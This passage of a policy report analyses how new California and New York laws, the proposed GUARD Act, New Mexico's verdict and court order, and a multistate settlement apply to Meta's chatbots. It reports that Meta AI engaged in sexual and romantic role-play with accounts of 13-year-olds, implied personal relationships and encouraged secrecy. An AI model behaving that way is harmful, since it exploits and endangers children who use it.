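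The phrase "reasonable measures" leaves Meta a defence if a well-designed safeguard fails once. It would not have helped Meta defend its rulebook, because a company can hardly claim to prevent romance with children when its written standards permit it.

Other parts of the law limit how attached a child can become. By default, a chatbot may not carry memories of earlier conversations into new ones, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17. Children get one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits, so they protect even a child whose parents never look at the settings. Meta's topic lists and alerts, by contrast, work only if a parent sets up supervision.

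Companies must also assess the risks to children before they release a new chatbot or change one substantially. From 2029, larger companies must have an outside auditor check their compliance every two years. The auditor gets access to internal documents, and the company must publish a short summary. The full reports will stay confidential, but the summaries could eventually replace some of the guesswork about Meta's own tests.

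Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue only if the child suffered actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if the distress is serious. Many families would find such harm hard to prove because studies have not yet established how romantic role-play affects minors.

The bans on romance and obscene matter take effect on 1 July 2027. But the new law also deletes the 2025 law's duties towards known minors, and it sets no later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. If the deletion does too, neither the old rule on sexual material nor the new one will be in force for the first half of 2027. The gap may be a drafting mistake.

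### New York's law

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on 28 October 2026 that bars companies from providing minors with 12 "unsafe AI companion features". It takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* identifies the signed version as the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

One of these features is output, including text, that describes sexually explicit conduct. Companies also may not let a chatbot imply that it has a personal relationship with the minor, encourage secrecy, or suggest that it is a human character, real or fictional. Meta AI did nearly all of these things in the Journal's tests. The restriction on human characters seems to rule out most of Meta's AI characters for teenagers, including harmless ones such as a friendly basketball coach, because they are fictional humans.

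The law also bars a company from relying on a user's word that she is an adult, though the company may accept her word that she is a minor. It must offer more than one way of checking age and withhold the unsafe features until it has established that a user is an adult. The 13-year-old whose account lists her age as 19 would therefore get a teenager's protections unless another check wrongly classed her as an adult.

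California has a similar requirement but lets companies either determine a user's age from information the phone's operating system or app store supplies, or apply the children's protections to everyone. The second option requires no age checks, but adults would lose romantic role-play, which Meta has so far wanted to keep.

In New York, only the attorney general can sue. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, so if 1,000 teenagers each had one forbidden conversation and a court counted each as a violation, Meta could owe up to $25 million. Meta could easily afford that. It might worry more that the law also lets a court order it to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on that data.

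### Proposals in Congress

Senator Hawley and 19 other senators from both parties introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. According to his office, in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the bill would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with them. It would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The bill's official title also mentions age verification.

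The committee sent the amended version of *S. 3062* (U.S. Congress, 2026) to the full Senate on 11 May. A bill on the Senate's calendar is ready for a vote but is not guaranteed one.

In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed a milder bill than the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from companion chatbots altogether. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that their bill would prohibit romantic interactions between chatbots and children, the behaviour the Journal found, and require safeguards for parents.

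The two chambers have also disagreed about children's online safety in general. The House passed a package of bills on 29 June 2026 that differs from the Senate's versions, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee approved four proposals in August, some about chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

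Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that by mid-November some senators hoped to attach online-safety measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They had little time left, because any bill not yet law lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027.

### Which of the Journal's findings the laws would cover

The table shows how each measure would have applied to the Journal's tests if it had been in force in early 2025. The entries for the GUARD Act are based on Hawley's description of it.

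| Finding | California 2025 | California 2026 | New York | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual role-play in words with accounts registered to 13-year-olds | Mostly legal | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Romance with the same accounts | Legal | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if the chatbot counts as an AI companion |
| Sexual role-play with a user who only states that she is a minor | Mostly legal | Depends on the age check | Forbidden unless a check had classed her as an adult | Probably depends on the age check |
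| Adults' romances with characters posing as minors | Legal | Legal | Legal | Apparently legal |

The largest gap, shown in the bottom row, is romantic role-play between adults and chatbots playing minors. Both the states and Meta's own safety staff had objected to it, but these measures protect users who are minors, so they do not cover a 43-year-old man who courts a fictional high-school student.

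Free-speech law may partly explain the omission. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated sexual images that appeared to show minors, largely because no real child was involved in making them. Written fiction is probably at least as well protected unless it is obscene. For now, Meta's own rules mostly determine whether adults can have such conversations on its apps.

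### Objections to the laws

Critics of New York's law mainly object to its breadth. It forbids chatbots to give minors "personal opinions", flatter them or ask unprompted about their feelings. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection non-profit, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that the opening of her essay is excellent, it's hard to tell whether that is feedback or the kind of flattery the law forbids.

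The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would have covered homework tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants. The signed law exempts customer-service and technical tools only if they can't discuss anything outside their purpose, so it still covers a general assistant that helps with homework.

Jim Steyer, who heads Common Sense Media, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". His organisation helped to develop the bill, but he is probably right about its strength. That strength could also make it vulnerable in court, because the ban on opinions, unlike the ban on sexual content, is not easy to defend under the First Amendment. The law allows judges to strike out one part and keep the rest, so the rule on sexual role-play could survive a successful challenge to the vaguer rules.

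*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues against age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose considers them ineffective ideas borrowed from social media law, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Legislators have introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose warns that differing state rules would be complicated for companies to follow and would do little for children.

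Sexual role-play with 13-year-olds is a documented problem, so a narrow ban on it could fit Ambrose's own standard.

The objection to age checks is more serious, because a company can't find the minors without checking adults too. New York's legislators tried to limit the intrusion by requiring at least one method of checking age that either works without government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the company. Companies must also delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. These rules reduce the risk to privacy, but they don't reduce the number of mistakes the checks make.

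Industry's position is also mixed. In April 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed an early version of Adam's Law unless legislators amended it, but called the bill an important step in the right direction. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. If general assistants were exempt, the rules would not apply to Meta AI, the subject of the Journal's most serious finding.

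## The New Mexico verdict and the settlement with other states

New Mexico sued Meta on 5 December 2023, well before states began to pass laws on companion chatbots. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, relied on the Unfair Practices Act, a general consumer-protection law, and on the much older law of public nuisance. The lawsuit was originally about human predators who used Facebook and Instagram to find children, and chatbots became an issue only in the last months before the trial.

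### From human predators to chatbots

Before New Mexico sued, state investigators opened decoy accounts in the names of invented children aged 14 or younger. According to the complaint, these accounts were shown sexual material they had not looked for, and adults contacted them to ask for sexual pictures. The Journal's reporters later used a similar method to test what Meta's chatbots would write, whereas the investigators were watching other users and the software that recommends accounts and posts.

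The state accused Meta of telling the public that its platforms were safe despite warnings from its own staff. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing on the case, also lists claims that Meta's software steered children towards predatory adults, that its age checks were ineffective and that Meta designed its apps to be addictive. To avoid Section 230, the state sued over Meta's own design and statements.

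Meta's internal records supported the claim about recommendations. According to a June 2019 document cited by the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to groomers were teenagers. In 2020 a Meta employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature led to 80 percent of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules.

New Mexico sued Meta less than three months after the company released Meta AI, so chatbots became part of the case late. The state won access to Meta's chatbot records only in November 2025, but it had the 2024 messages about romantic characters by the time the trial opened.

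### The verdict and the $375 million penalty

The jury trial ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026. Jurors took less than a day to find Meta liable under the Unfair Practices Act. They found, among other things, that Meta had enabled child sexual exploitation and made false statements about children's safety online, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026). *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (Lee, 2026) reported that jurors also found Meta harmful to children's mental health.

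The act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. The judge told jurors to count one violation for each person under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. The jury settled on 75,000 people and chose the maximum penalty, for a total of $375 million.

An expert witness reported from Meta's data that about 180,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram in an average month between 2018 and 2024. The jury's number is about 42 percent of that average, but a smaller share of all the teenagers who used Instagram in those years, because some turned 18 and younger ones took their place.

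### Whether the jury decided anything about chatbots

Jurors heard some evidence about chatbots, including Damon McCoy's testimony on Meta's red-team results from June 2025.

As far as the court's account shows, the verdict contains no separate decision about chatbots. The jury counted young people who had not been properly warned, and the instruction on counting them referred only to "the alleged risks". One juror could have included a teenager who would have left Instagram on learning what its chatbots might say, while another reached the same total by considering only predators and addictive design, so there is no way to divide the 75,000 violations, or the $375 million, between those risks.

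In August, the judge made a finding about sexualised use of Meta's chatbots. He based it on testimony that the child-exploitation expert Brian Levine gave on 7 May, six weeks after the verdict, in a second trial, held without a jury.

News reports would therefore be wrong to describe the $375 million as a punishment for Meta's chatbots. The verdict still helps future plaintiffs more generally, because it shows that a jury will hold Meta responsible under ordinary consumer law for what it tells families about safety. A plaintiff suing over the sexual role-play could make the same argument about Meta's guide for parents.

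### The nuisance trial and the factory

The second trial, from 4 to 22 May 2026, was about whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everybody. Typical nuisances in New Mexico's case law are a smoky junkyard or a sewage plant that pollutes groundwater. A court can order whoever is responsible to stop the nuisance and clean it up, a remedy called abatement.

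New Mexico asked for $3.7 billion, according to Salvatore's *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (2026). The state also wanted Meta to run its platforms differently for young people, under an independent monitor, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

Meta argued that a court should treat it like a factory whose smoke harms the neighbours. The court could make the factory stop the emissions and repair existing damage, Meta said, but could not demolish it, interfere with what it made, or charge it for illnesses the smoke had not caused. Judge Bryan Biedscheid accepted the analogy in his decision of 6 August but ruled against Meta. He wrote that the platforms were the factory, the posts and advertisements were its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children were the pollution. These harms spread to schools,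 hospitals and the police, so they affected the public as a whole.

Chatbots fit this analogy awkwardly because a sexual message from Meta AI to a 13-year-old is both the factory's product and its pollution. That could matter on appeal, since the judge said he was not trying to prohibit particular content.

Meta had also claimed protection under Section 230. The judge rejected this defence because the state was suing over the platforms' design, not users' posts. He discussed features such as recommendations, but not whether the law covers a chatbot's replies.

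The evidence of widespread harm was about social media too. Zachary Ward, the state's statistical expert, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies had not definitively established that social media causes such harm. The judge thought they were ignoring too much of the evidence and accepted Ward's estimate. The estimate provides almost no evidence about chatbots, because Ward used a 2023 survey of students, and Meta AI first appeared that year.

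### What the judge ordered

The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the jury's penalty, for a total of $942 million. Of the fund, $420 million is for treating young people and $90 million is for screening and assessment. The rest will pay for prevention, referrals and running the programme. The judge shortened the state's proposed 15-year plan because a plan that long would also have covered harms that do not yet exist.

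The judge also ordered changes to the platforms. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) mentions a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, mandatory warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. Torrez has described the chatbot term as "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". The state's briefing lists ten other measures, including a ban on overnight notifications for minors and stronger safeguards against sexual blackmail, but does not mention chatbots. The chatbot term was evidently a minor part of the 68-page ruling, though it is the part closest to what the Journal found.

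If Torrez's description is right, the term covers both the explicit role-play that Meta's rules already prohibited in early 2025 and the romance that those rules allowed. Meta says it now trains Meta AI not to have either kind of conversation with teenagers. The main change for Meta, then, is that it would have to answer to a court if it relaxed this policy in New Mexico. The state's briefing describes five years of supervision, with public reports to the court twice a year. Those reports could be valuable if they include how often Meta's chatbots break the rule.

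The ban would still depend on Meta knowing who is a minor. The judge did not require strict age verification. The state's briefing attributes this to judicial restraint, since he left that choice to the legislature, but it also lists "rigorous age verification" among the changes Meta must make. Presumably Meta has to improve its age checks without demanding documents from everyone.

The judge rejected the state's request to remove some features, including infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts, and autoplaying videos. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, quotes him as saying that changing such industry-wide features could make Meta less competitive and might conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230, because the features directly affect how content appears.

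Meta could use this reasoning against the chatbot term, because a rule against romantic replies restricts what appears on the screen more directly than a rule against infinite scroll does. As with the new state laws, a ban on explicit conversations would be easier to defend than a ban on mildly romantic ones.

Meta has said it will appeal the August ruling. The changes would apply only to children in New Mexico, and PBS reported that Meta has no deadline for introducing them. Appeals in cases this large often take a year or more, so the ban might not be put into practice for some time.

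### The settlement of August 2026

A much larger case ended less than three weeks later. In 2023, 33 states had sued Meta in federal court, claiming that it designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use, illegally collected data from children under 13 and misled families about the risks. A trial of claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled on 26 August. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

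The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, including many that had not joined the federal lawsuit. In *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office lists every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. The signatories include South Carolina, whose attorney general had sent Meta the letter about sexual role-play in May 2025.

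Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, of which about $12 billion is guaranteed. The other $5 billion or so depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar restrictions and payments. On the day it settled, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

Texas made a separate agreement with Meta, announced the same day. The two deals together are worth about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), so the Texas deal accounts for roughly $1 billion. This is why some reports refer to 51 attorneys general and $17 billion, while others include Texas and refer to 52 and $18 billion.

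The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, approved the main settlement on 26 August, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). Several earlier announcements had called it a proposal that still needed a court's approval. Each state receives its guaranteed payments only after a court has entered that state's own judgment, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

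### What the settlement means for chatbots

The settlement does not include New Mexico's ban on romantic and sexual chatbot conversations, according to Torrez. California's announcement does not mention chatbots, either in the claims it describes or in the changes Meta must make. Their absence is not very surprising in a case that began in 2023 and was mainly about how much time children spend on social media.

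Some of the general changes will still affect chatbots. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Teenagers should therefore lose access to Meta AI inside Instagram during those hours, but they might continue on WhatsApp or in the separate Meta AI app, which the announced changes do not cover. The changes also do not affect what the chatbot writes during permitted hours.

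The duty to estimate users' ages is likely to matter more. Within a year, Meta has to sort its users into children under 13, teenagers and adults, and meet set standards of accuracy. More teenagers with false birth dates could then get Meta's existing safeguards. For example, if 20,000 teenagers had accounts that listed them as adults, and Meta's software went from detecting 80 percent of them to 95 percent, 3,000 more would get those safeguards, even without a rule about chatbots.

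Better age checks require data about children, but federal law restricts collecting it from those under 13. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture* reports that the attorneys general gave up certain claims over the data Meta needs to detect these children. Meta may generally keep age data only long enough to establish a user's age group. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the settlement would subject all users to "invasive age assurance".

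An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, with access to its staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. The auditor can report concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorney general offices. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

This is far more access than any outside tester of Meta AI has had. However, the auditor checks only the changes the settlement requires, including whether Meta recognises teenagers, but probably not whether Meta AI flirts with them. The public may not learn much either way. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

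Meta also accepted a court order not to make false or misleading statements about its safety features. If Meta told parents that its chatbots could not have romantic conversations with teenagers, and tests showed that they often did, a state could argue that Meta had violated the order. Meta might answer that the order covers only the social media features at issue in the lawsuit.

A similar disagreement could arise over whether the states can still sue Meta for what its chatbots did in 2025. A state would argue that sexual role-play was never part of a case about compulsive use, and that the Journal exposed it long after the case began. Meta would probably argue that the states settled their claims about children's safety on its apps. The result depends on how broadly a court reads the states' release of claims. The announced claims suggest a narrow reading, but companies rarely agree to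 pay billions without seeking broad protection from further lawsuits.

The settlement does not affect lawsuits by individuals or school districts, so it does not stop parents from suing over their own child's conversations with Meta AI.

### Which state got the better deal

Torrez told Fortune he had hoped a national settlement would match "the full strength of the protections New Mexico secured in court". *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Torrez named two protections missing from the settlement: the ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations, and stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages. He still called the settlement historic and said it represented real progress.

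He is right about chatbots, but the settlement is not weaker on every point.

| Subject | New Mexico | Settlement with 51 attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual chatbot conversations with minors | Banned, according to Torrez | No such ban, according to Torrez |
| Time limit for users under 18 | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Age checks | No strict verification | Three age groups, with required accuracy |
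| Oversight | Public reports to the court twice a year | Independent auditor, with reports that are apparently confidential |
| Money | $942 million | About $12 billion guaranteed, up to $17.1 billion |
| Position after the decision | Meta said it would appeal | Approved by a federal judge |

The settlement's default limit of two hours a day comes to about 60 hours a month, a third lower than New Mexico's. The settlement also has more precise requirements for estimating age, which any chatbot rule for minors depends on.

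New Mexico was awarded much more money for its size than the other states. It has about 2.1 million people, so its $942 million award is roughly $450 per person. California has about 39 million people and can receive at most about $2.2 billion, or $56 per person. But New Mexico had to win two trials to get its award and could still lose some or all of it on appeal. The other states gave up the chance of a larger award in return for money and changes they could count on.

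California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office led the settlement, did not answer Torrez's criticism directly. His office had not responded to Fortune's request for comment beyond its public statements, in which Bonta said the deal "addresses the concerns at the core of our lawsuit" and gives children enforceable protections "right now, no more waiting". Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said it would end dangerous practices and provide meaningful relief, according to the Free Speech Center. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) called it a monumental victory.

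Bonta's first point is the better defence of leaving chatbots out of the settlement, because the states had prepared a case about compulsive use and a demand about sexual role-play would have needed different evidence. His point about speed is also fair, since Meta had agreed to make its changes within months, while New Mexico's order had no deadline. Calvert (2026) adds in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that both sides compromise in any settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied.

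The attorneys general had known about the Journal's findings for more than a year, and Meta was already telling parents that its AI would not have romantic conversations with teenagers. If Meta's safeguards worked, putting that promise into the settlement would have required little more of the company. Without it, a 13-year-old in Ohio depends on a policy that Meta can change, at least until a state or federal law covers her.

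Even after the August ruling, Torrez complained that decades-old laws limited his office's ability to protect children online, according to KANW (2026). The court order he won binds only Meta, so it would not protect a New Mexico teenager who used another company's chatbot. Days before the Oakland trial began, he was already drafting a state law to extend child-safety protections to AI chatbots.
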